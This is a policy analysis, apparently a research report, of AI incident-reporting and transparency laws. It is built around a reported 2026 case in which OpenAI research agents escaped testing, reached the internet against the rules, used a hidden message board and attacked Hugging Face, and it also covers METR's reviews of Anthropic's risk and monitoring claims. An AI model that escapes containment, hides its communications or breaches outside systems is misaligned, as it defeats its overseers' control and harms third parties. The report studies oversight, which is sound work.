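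A Commission official gave Euronews the opposing view. The Commission won't enforce the Act while a model is only being tested, but it believes the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market. It compares such a model to a virus that escapes from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the attack affected customers in the EU. MLex (2026) points out that the exemption explicitly excludes testing in real-world conditions, which gives the Commission's argument some support. But that exclusion was presumably written for tests that a developer intends to run in the real world.

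The exemption seems unlikely to cover GPT-5.6 Sol in any case. Digital SME, a European association of small technology companies, says that model was already available in Europe, so its developer had a duty to report serious incidents. OpenAI says the research model drove most of the attack, but that agents using GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public data set. OpenAI could argue that it only had to report that part of the attack. It would have a much stronger case if the research model had acted alone.

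Even if the Act applies, the attack may not have been serious enough to require a report. Fischer and Presta note that it caused no death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of fundamental rights or serious harm to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident. Commission guidance counts cybersecurity breaches, but it isn't binding. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report the attack, but that the law may not cover future incidents. Their reading seems the best one, but the law is unclear and a court could easily disagree.

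A company might file a report it doesn't owe because filing takes little effort and not filing is risky. The EU's Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, states that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that this statement was meant for cases where the duty to report is in doubt. Hennis assumed that the report concerned the wiki, but the reasoning applies equally if it concerned Hugging Face.

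### What governments did next

Several governments acted after these disclosures. Under the test set out earlier, a report changed a decision if officials had it before deciding, relied on it, and would otherwise have acted differently or at a different time. The table applies this test to legally required reports.

| Decision | How the information probably reached officials | Did a required report change it? |
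|---|---|---|
| California's attorney general investigates the OpenAI attack, summer 2026 | Public statements by Hugging Face and OpenAI | No; the state said the attack fell below its reporting threshold |
| Governor Newsom orders AI safety plans, September | Company announcements, press and outside researchers | No |
| US Federal Trade Commission demands documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, October | Public accounts | No; no federal reporting duty existed |
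| EU AI Office sends formal requests to both companies, by October | Private contact, OpenAI's incident report, public accounts | Unclear |
| Australia plans tougher AI rules, by November | OpenAI's email, then the press | No; OpenAI appears to have sent it voluntarily |

Voluntary disclosure does better on the test than the legal duties. Attorney General Rob Bonta's investigation concerns the attack itself, so he needed to know that a California company was behind it. Hugging Face might have named OpenAI eventually, but OpenAI's announcement almost certainly let him start sooner.

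Newsom's order is harder to trace to any one disclosure. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that he told state agencies to develop AI safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, amid alarm over rogue AI incidents. By mid-September the public knew about the incidents involving Hugging Face, Anthropic, Meta, the wiki and RubyGems. Newsom would probably still have issued the order if any one of them had stayed secret, but if all of them had, it is difficult to see why he would have returned to a bill he had rejected.

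The case is clearer in Australia, where OpenAI's email probably passes the test, even though it arrived late and in the wrong place. The government could hardly have responded to a breach it didn't know about, and because the breach was of its own health portal, it had a reason to act that most governments lacked. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable", and by November the government was planning a crackdown, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Other countries' incidents might have led Australia to tighten its rules anyway, but probably not as soon.

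OpenAI's formal report could have influenced the questions the EU's AI Office later asked. The Commission was examining the report's substance, and its spokesperson, Regnier, said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the measures a company plans to take. But the attack was so well known that the Office would very likely have questioned OpenAI even without a report.

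American officials had to use general investigative powers to learn more. Mission Local reports that members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI and got little. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has stronger powers. In September it confirmed that it was investigating AI companies, and on 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are compulsory requests for documents, according to press reports summarised by Bot Mutiny.

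These investigations may not lead to penalties. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal hacking law applies to people who intentionally access a computer without permission, and it isn't clear who that person would be when an agent acts alone. A nonprofit has also sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit.

### Failed duties or useful pressure

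The reporting duties seem to have failed in these events. California's law had been in force for six months when the agents reached Hugging Face, and by the end of November no breakout had clearly met its definition of a critical safety incident. The United States had no federal reporting duty. In the EU, OpenAI reported an attack that was already public but didn't report the wiki, which nobody outside the company had yet connected to OpenAI.

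A duty can also work indirectly, by making a company expect worse consequences later if it stays silent. OpenAI and Anthropic both went to the European Commission early, shortly before it gained the power to fine them. OpenAI also filed a formal report that some lawyers think it didn't have to file. The prospect of fines probably played some part in these decisions.

But OpenAI was subject to the same law when its leaders knew about the wiki takeover for weeks and said nothing until outside researchers exposed it. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report serious incidents narrowly. The threat of a fine may have made OpenAI more forthcoming about the most prominent incident, but it didn't make the company forthcoming in general.

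Public scrutiny explains the pattern better. OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack within a day or so of discovering it, when the victim was already investigating. It waited a month to tell Australia, which seems not to have known that anything was wrong, and Google waited nearly two months, until a newspaper contacted it. OpenAI's disclosure framework came only after outsiders had exposed two of its incidents. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a cybersecurity expert, calling the Hugging Face announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI did use the announcement to promote its models' abilities to defenders, but it also admitted to something that could expose it to lawsuits.

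This comparison covers only a handful of incidents, all of which became public. It leaves out any that developers reported confidentially, which would count in favour of the duties, and any that they concealed. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, independent experts who advise the AI Office have raised concerns that many incidents go unreported.

Developers' silence about incidents has already proved misleading once. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that other developers, including Google DeepMind and Meta, might have had them too. By the end of November, the public knew of incidents at both Google DeepMind and Meta.

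### Reporting an escape before it becomes an attack

On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called for governments to make AI companies disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI asked California legislators on 21 August to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, make developers monitor those models for serious incidents, and require stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 the year before.

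OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for requesting the change. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new requirements could protect OpenAI by raising its smaller competitors' costs, though he added that they might still be needed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The request came late in the legislative session, and the law's definition of an incident was still narrow at the end of November.

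A more basic weakness of the proposal is that it may leave out the earlier events that could have warned officials. OpenAI wanted to define a serious incident as conduct that could get past an outside organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. That would cover the Hugging Face attack but probably not the takeover of a disused wiki, and it might not cover agents that reach the internet against the rules but haven't yet attacked anyone.

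OpenAI had three chances to notice that its agents were getting out of control before they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. The table compares how New York's future 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline would apply if the law had required a report each time. It assumes that the first signs were seen on 26 May.

| What OpenAI saw | Report due within 72 hours | Report due within 15 days |
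|---|---|---|
| Forbidden internet access, about 26 May | 29 May | 10 June |
| Message board found after an alert, 27 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| Internal server compromised, 5 July | 8 July | 20 July |

All three reports would have arrived before the attack under a 72-hour deadline, but only the report from May would have under a 15-day deadline. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised each event as reportable, which is doubtful. One of the company's own teams had seen agents using the message board in May, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about it or understand its significance. Because a developer can't report what its staff haven't shared internally, a wider duty would also have to require companies to pass warnings up to their leaders.

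OpenAI's handling of a software flaw suggests that fast reporting is possible. On 6 July, a day after opening its security incident, the company told the maker of the compromised server software about the weakness its agents had exploited. Security teams have long-established practices for reporting such flaws, but nothing comparable existed for reporting the agents' behaviour.

The EU's Code comes closest to covering such early signs. Hennis notes that the Code requires signatories to reconsider their safety frameworks and update their Model Reports when serious incidents or "near misses" cast doubt on their risk assessments. The AI Act doesn't mention near misses, and the Code doesn't require a separate report for each one.

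An early report would have been most useful to an authority that could question OpenAI and stop the tests. California's Office of Emergency Services has no power to stop them. It could have warned other companies that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet, but in early July nobody knew that Hugging Face would be the target. The office's best response would probably have been to ask OpenAI why the tests were still running. OpenAI restarted them on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet the next day.

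## Audits of what developers publish

Incident reports and internal-use summaries are confidential, but anyone can read the documents that developers have to publish. Researchers have graded some of these against written criteria. A good grade means that a document covers the right subjects in enough detail, not that it is true or that anyone has used it. Checking whether it is true requires access to the developer's records. The evaluation group METR got some such access at Anthropic in 2026.

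### Training-data summaries in the EU

Developers must publish a summary of the training data for each general-purpose model they have put on the EU market since August 2025. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the summaries are meant to help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, looked for the summaries as the Commission gained the power to fine developers. It reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (7 August 2026) that it had found 39 summaries and graded 38 of them. It thought about 20 more were missing, not counting those for older models, which developers have until August 2027 to publish.

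Most summaries got a C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Blankvoort and colleagues, who developed the grading method, call a summary transparent if it is clear, structured, accurate and consistent, and useful if it lets people understand the training and act on what they learn. For example, many developers write that they used Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, without saying which version. This is clear, but each version covers a different period, so a newspaper can't look up whether its articles were included.

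The EU's template also asks which web domains a developer collected data from, but none of the developers named specific sites. It asks for the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, because site owners need the names to block the crawlers. Mistral and some others left the names out. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a particular method to filter illegal content, so a reader can't tell whether it did. xAI's summary for its Grok model doesn't mention removing child sexual abuse material.

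Google covered whole families of models in one document, even where it had trained them quite differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, which shows that developers can provide this detail, and the summaries often revealed important differences. OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face attack. The lab accepts that OpenAI may not owe a second summary if it built Sol from Luna without significant changes.

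MiniMax was the only Chinese developer whose summary the lab could find, although DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and others had also released models recently. Some of these companies may not have to publish a summary, since the duty applies only to models on the EU market.

The number of missing summaries is uncertain because published ones are hard to find. The lab came across Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's more or less by accident, and OpenAI's was on a general help page. Maynard, who collected summaries for a personal blog, points out that nobody keeps a register of them, so finding out who has published takes research. The lab's project page, *GPAI Training Transparency*, gives the number of models missing a summary as 46 instead of 20. Researchers counted a summary as missing when they couldn't find it, so some developers may have published theirs where nobody looked.

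Even so, developers published much more as the fines approached. By March 2026, only four developers had published summaries, all for small or open-source models, according to ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026). Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* had suggested that developers were buying time until enforcement began and waiting for someone else to publish first. Although the March figure counts developers and the August one counts documents, the increase is large, and the threat of fines is the most obvious explanation. That threat seems to have done more to get documents published than to make them usefully detailed.

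According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, the Commission doesn't plan to audit the content of the summaries, but it can act on complaints or on alerts from its scientific panel. That makes outside audits more important. The lab was sharing its findings with the AI Office, and on 24 August the Office sent formal questions to companies, including some without a summary. The lab's list could have helped officials choose whom to ask, but they could also have compiled their own, so there is no good evidence that the audit changed the decision.

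The grading method counts accuracy as part of transparency, but the graders can't see the training data, so a developer could earn a high grade with a clear, specific and false summary. The usefulness grade has a similar limit, because it measures whether a copyright holder could act on a summary, not whether any has done so.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers far more than training data, with researchers scoring each company on 100 indicators, such as whether it discloses the wages it pays people to label data. Ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 in the first edition, in October 2023, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

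Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition added indicators on how companies acquire data and monitor the use of their models, and it made several existing ones harder to satisfy. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also scored four of its 13 companies for the first time: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI. If those four averaged 20, for example, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for roughly half the fall. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31. That drop is better evidence that a company became more secretive, though Meta also faced the harder criteria.

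Companies disclosed least about their training data and training compute. The lack of compute figures is a problem for regulators because their reporting thresholds depend on compute, and outsiders can't easily check unpublished figures.

The 2025 index appeared in December, before California's duties began and eight months before the EU could impose fines, so it can serve only as a baseline for judging these laws. Stanford HAI concluded that transparency depended mainly on how much each company prioritised it, not on industry-wide incentives. If the laws are working, companies' scores on the subjects the laws cover should become more alike in later editions.

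However, a total score isn't much help to a safety agency. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company that discloses nothing about a dangerous ability can make up the lost point by disclosing what it pays its data workers. An agency would do better to look at the few indicators relevant to decisions it can make.

### Frameworks and risk reports

Frontier AI frameworks are harder to score because each developer defines its own risk levels and safeguards. METR's December 2025 comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, covers the components that companies' commitments share, according to METR's *Updates* page. Comparing components can show that a company has left out a subject such as the security of its model weights, but it is less useful for judging how firm the company's commitments are.

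The old version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risk, set out capability levels, the safeguards each level required, and a commitment to pause (Williams and Freund, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). The newer version separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Both versions could get full marks on a checklist of the subjects a framework should cover. But if a developer made the same change to the framework it publishes under California law, the Attorney General would have fewer promises to enforce.

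Model cards, the documents that developers release with a model, also raise the question of whether the evidence supports the conclusions. The closest examples of an audit that checks this are METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company presents its argument about how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe. METR assesses whether Anthropic has provided enough information and whether the reasoning is sound, but doesn't give a score.

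In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic counted one missing answer as a "no". It also overlooked the chance that AI could greatly speed up research well before fully automating it.

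METR based its agreement largely on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests of the model. An auditor using a checklist would probably have given Anthropic credit for publishing survey results, but METR could see that those results provided little information about the risk. METR could find the miscounted answer because it had access to unpublished material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's report depended substantially on evidence that wasn't public.

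### What reviewers with private access found

METR published two further reviews of Anthropic's August risk report in the autumn. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), covered the danger of a model acting against its developer's intentions. The reviewers had the internal version of the report but little else. Anthropic could have redacted or blocked their review but did neither.

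Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do great harm. They gave much less credit to the safeguards and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

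METR had much more access for its second project, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power and headcount, and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR takes no payment for this work, though AI companies give it free use of their models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

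METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On one composite of benchmarks, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

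The public can't fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) adds that METR worked from records and interviews, that it didn't try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. So even a reviewer with unusually good access depended on the developer for most of its evidence.

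In the same investigation, METR compared the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

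The number two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress, if AI plausibly accounts for much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring further acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

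### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in a prospectus for investors that it had met the threshold. It had to file the prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph.

| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic or METR disclosed about the speed-up |
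|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Less than a factor of two |
| August | Private risk report | Just under two; plausibly above it |
| 26 October | Original prospectus | Anthropic might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | First amendment | This had already happened; Anthropic might "imminently meet" the threshold |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | About two; 1.3 or 3 wouldn't be surprising |
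| 9 November | System card for Claude Mythos 5.2 | The model probably hadn't met the threshold by itself |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Anthropic had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models |

The last two entries are compatible because the system card covers one model, while the amendment covers Anthropic's overall rate of progress. But Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. An official who followed only the company's safety publications could have missed one of the most important safety disclosures of the year.

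Companies have a strong reason to be candid in a prospectus, since investors can sue over material misstatements, but the government has not necessarily checked the contents. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) warns that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged the prospectus's accuracy or adequacy. The second amendment to the registration statement leaves out which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected and when.

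The end of President Biden's order left a gap in information about the scale of developers' computing power, which the filings partly fill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the first amendment to Anthropic's filing put its commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. A dollar total gives officials a sense of a company's plans, but doesn't show where the chips will be or what the company will train on them.

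Investors also want different information than safety officials do. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that Anthropic's prospectus mentioned existential risk only briefly and presented using AI to build better AI as the core of the business plan. A developer that never sells shares to the public also doesn't have to file a prospectus. Securities filings are therefore a useful supplement to reporting duties, but they would be an unreliable replacement.

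### Governments that see only the public version

Some governments can get more than the published documents. The EU's AI Office can demand internal documents, and California may have learned something about the speed-up from Anthropic's confidential summaries of internal use. But an Australian minister or a member of Congress would normally start with the public report.

The difference between "less than two" and "just under two, plausibly more" could easily change a decision. In the earlier forecasting example, it was worth preparing for a new risk once its chance exceeded 10%. A reader of the public wording might reasonably have thought there was almost no chance that Anthropic had already doubled its pace. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the chance of a doubling was probably below half, but it could still have been well above 10%. A government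 that saw the private version in August could have started preparing nearly three months before METR published its findings.

Unreleased models caused a similar problem. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that, judging only by public models, one could argue that Anthropic had made a single jump with its Mythos model and otherwise progressed at its old rate. Scores from internal models made a lasting acceleration look much more likely. Officials who track progress through product launches would therefore tend to notice a change late.

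Neither audit method described above would have caught this problem. The public wording was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two, and a grader with a checklist would have marked the subject as covered. METR found the problem because it could read both versions.

Officials could rely on METR's conclusions without seeing the evidence, which for now is much better than nothing. But according to Brinsa, METR noted that the redactions left readers depending on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments, particularly while companies don't make standardised claims that others can test. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and suggests Congress obtain METR's full report. A subpoena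 would give legislators the evidence, but they would still need people able to interpret it.

### Security and trade secrets

Anthropic said its redactions from METR's assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, accepted that the redactions left outsiders less able to check METR's work, but said that the details had commercial value and that rivals could use them to speed up. The concern about speeding up rivals is serious even for people who care only about safety, because if AI research is already moving dangerously fast, it would be a mistake to publish details that accelerate it.

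Security can also justify omissions. The public risk report leaves out specific ways to disable Anthropic's monitoring of its own models, partly to keep them out of future models' training data. An attacker or a misaligned model could use such details directly.

Both arguments are much stronger against publishing the information than against giving it to an authority in confidence. Sharing it with anyone carries some risk. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. A government agency would be an even more attractive target, which is a good reason for officials to inspect the most sensitive evidence at the developer's offices instead of keeping copies.

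Secrecy is harder to defend for some of the other missing information. Knowing which version of Common Crawl a developer used would do little to help a hacker, and website owners can't use a crawler's name unless it is public. A full list of the sites a developer collected data from could reveal more to competitors. But the template calls for domains, and developers that consider this unreasonable should say so openly instead of giving a vague answer.

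Not all reviews are redacted this extensively. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Apart from exceptions that METR noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since information about what makes research faster is worth more to a competitor than information about the risk from agents.

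At a minimum, developers could disclose what kind of evidence they have withheld and whether it would change a reader's conclusion, as METR did. California similarly requires developers to describe their redactions, but that rule wouldn't cover a change like the one in Anthropic's August report, where the company described a number less precisely in public than in private instead of redacting it.

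## Checks on self-reported training compute and reporting thresholds

For most of the reports that European and American laws require, training compute determines which developers must file them, but none of these laws requires anyone to check the developer's own total.

### Two ways to count the operations

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods for estimating training compute, but developers may use another.

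One method starts from the model's design. In a "dense" model, every parameter (roughly, every weight) helps process every token, which is a word or part of a word. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to adjust the weights:

*training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens*

The other method starts from the hardware:

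*training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × utilisation*

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because the chips spend time waiting for data.

For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the design method gives 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The hardware method gives the same figure if the developer used 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 26 days at 40% utilisation.

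In practice, the inputs are less certain. If utilisation was actually 45%, the total would be 1.01 × 10^25, and the developer would have to notify the AI Office. The Commission assumed 50% in its worked examples. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so applying the design formula to all of them would greatly overstate the total. Hardware totals can include calculations that chips repeat to save memory, which the Commission does not count.

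The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10^25. If an honest estimate falls between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, regulators can't tell from it whether the model is above or below the 10^25 threshold.

A notification must give the total training compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. But a developer whose estimate falls just below the threshold sends no notification, so officials don't automatically see the calculations they would most want to check.

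### What outsiders can estimate

Epoch AI keeps the best-known public list of large models. A version that runs to mid-2025 lists 33 models trained with more than 10^25 operations and another 22 that might have been. Epoch rates nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. It took the total directly from the developer's announcement only for Inflection-2. Most of the other high-precision estimates come from parameter counts and the size of the training data.

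If a developer hasn't published enough detail, Epoch can estimate a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. When Epoch tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range from 1.1 to 5. The method wrongly placed two models above the EU threshold. It estimated 1.5 × 10^25 for Qwen-2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, and 2.0 × 10^25 for a Llama 3 model, when the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24. These were the two models closest to the threshold, where a regulator most needs an accurate figure.

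Epoch estimates GPT-4o's training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If that is off by a factor of five, the true figure could be below the EU's threshold or above California's. Epoch sometimes has little information to work from. Inflection-2.5's developer disclosed only that it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI hadn't published how much that was. Epoch's own GPT-4 estimate implied 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP for Inflection-2.5, but Epoch raised this to 10^25 because the model outperformed Inflection-2.

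Outside estimates of training compute can identify models far above the EU threshold, such as xAI's Grok-3, which Epoch puts at 46 times the threshold. But they are far too rough to justify accusing a developer of hiding a model that barely crossed it.

How many models now exceed the thresholds is unclear. The Epoch estimates from May 2026 cited earlier put about 18 models above the EU threshold, three of them above 10^26. But Epoch's older list already had 33, and a model can't drop back below a threshold it has crossed. The count of 18 is probably too low, perhaps because it leaves out speculative estimates or older models.

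The figure of three also looks low against Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), which projected around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with about 10 in a conservative scenario and 80 in an aggressive one. Developers may have trained fewer large models than expected, or they may have stopped publishing the details Epoch needs. Secrecy probably explains part of the gap, since Epoch couldn't estimate training compute for eight of the 33 models in the older list, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch also can't count models that companies never reveal.

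### What goes into the total

The total also depends on what a developer includes. The EU's general rule is to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. California's legal definition is shorter and leaves open most choices about what to count.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted, except for training separate models that score the answers | Counted |
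| Generating synthetic training data | Counted, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model to distil from | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Training weights that the developer merges or reuses | Counted | Counted when the developer modifies an earlier model; merging not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not counted if they only taught staff something | Not mentioned |
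| Safety tests | Not counted | Not mentioned |
| Answering users | Not counted | Not mentioned |

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which follow the main training run, used to account for little of a model's training compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put this later training at 10–20% of the total, and many expect that share to grow. If the main run takes 9 × 10^25 operations and later training makes up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10^26, above California's threshold.

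Synthetic data could make a bigger difference. A dense model with a trillion parameters needs about 10^25 operations to generate five trillion tokens. In the EU, a developer that trained even a small model on those tokens and kept them private would have to count those operations, as well as any used to generate text it discarded. In California, a developer could reasonably leave them all out. The EU's exception for public data is odd because a developer could lower its total by publishing the data, though competitors could then use it too.

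Distillation is probably the largest gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which can take much less computation than training an equally capable model from scratch. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) suggests that regulators allow for savings of up to about ten times, though its figures come from experiments that weren't designed to measure this. A student trained with 2 × 10^25 operations might then match a model trained with 2 × 10^26. In California, the developer would have to publish a transparency report when it released the 2 × 10^26 model but not when it released the student.

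New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models. Legislators dropped that provision when they aligned the law with California's, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

An unreleased teacher model may still fall under the EU's AI Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that the Act exempts models they keep in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if a company uses it internally for processes essential to a product it provides to others. A teacher might qualify if the company needs it to make the model it sells, but the Commission's guidelines don't give that example.

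The rules also differ when one company modifies another's model. In the EU, the second company normally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 9 × 10^24 without taking on those duties. If the company can't find out or estimate a systemic-risk model's original training compute, the limit is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24. SB 53 applies to a developer that itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to cross the threshold, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model probably isn't covered.

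Some training runs fail partway through and restart from a saved copy of the model. Under the EU's general rule, the wasted compute probably doesn't count toward the training total, but the Commission's list of exclusions doesn't mention restarts.

Neither regime counts the computation a model uses to answer questions. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation per answer can make up for using roughly 100 times less in training. They want regulators to take this into account, which would be difficult because a developer can't know before training how long its customers will let the model run on each question.

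### Revenue and corporate structure

California's $500 million revenue test includes affiliates' revenue, so moving AI research into a subsidiary wouldn't avoid the heavier duties. Affiliates include any company that controls the developer, any company the developer controls, and any company under the same control.

However, an investor that funds a laboratory without controlling it isn't an affiliate. A well-funded laboratory that sells nothing could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety framework or send the state internal-use summaries. It would have to produce only basic transparency reports and incident reports. The test also lags behind growth because it uses the previous year's revenue. A company that first passes $500 million in 2027 won't face the heavier duties until January 2028.

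New York's original test would have handled the laboratory better. According to Cooley, it covered companies that spent more than $5 million on computing for one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. But revenue is easier to verify because it appears in the accounts companies already prepare for tax authorities and investors, and those accounts don't usually show how much computing went into each model.

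### Whether developers are avoiding the thresholds

No public evidence shows that a developer has kept a model below a threshold, or arranged its corporate structure, to avoid reporting. Pistillo and Villalobos describe techniques that developers could use to do this, but no actual cases.

A small model isn't by itself evidence that a company is avoiding a reporting threshold. Distilled models are cheaper to run and answer faster, so companies would make them even without a reporting law. OpenAI had an obvious commercial reason to release o1-mini, the small model that Ball and Ramakrishnan use to criticise compute thresholds, as a cheaper version alongside the larger o1.

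An unusual number of models just below a threshold would be a warning sign that companies are trying to avoid reporting duties. Epoch's main list can't show this because it includes only models above 10^25 FLOP, and errors of a factor of two would obscure the pattern anyway. Six of the listed models are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold that a company trying to avoid the EU's duties would stay below. All six predate those duties, so they are more useful as a baseline.

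The AI Office could run a better test by requesting training compute figures from developers and checking whether many models were trained with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the systemic-risk threshold. Developers must include training compute in their technical documentation even for models below the threshold, though some open-source developers are exempt. With so few models, a cluster would justify questions but wouldn't prove that developers meant to stay below the threshold.

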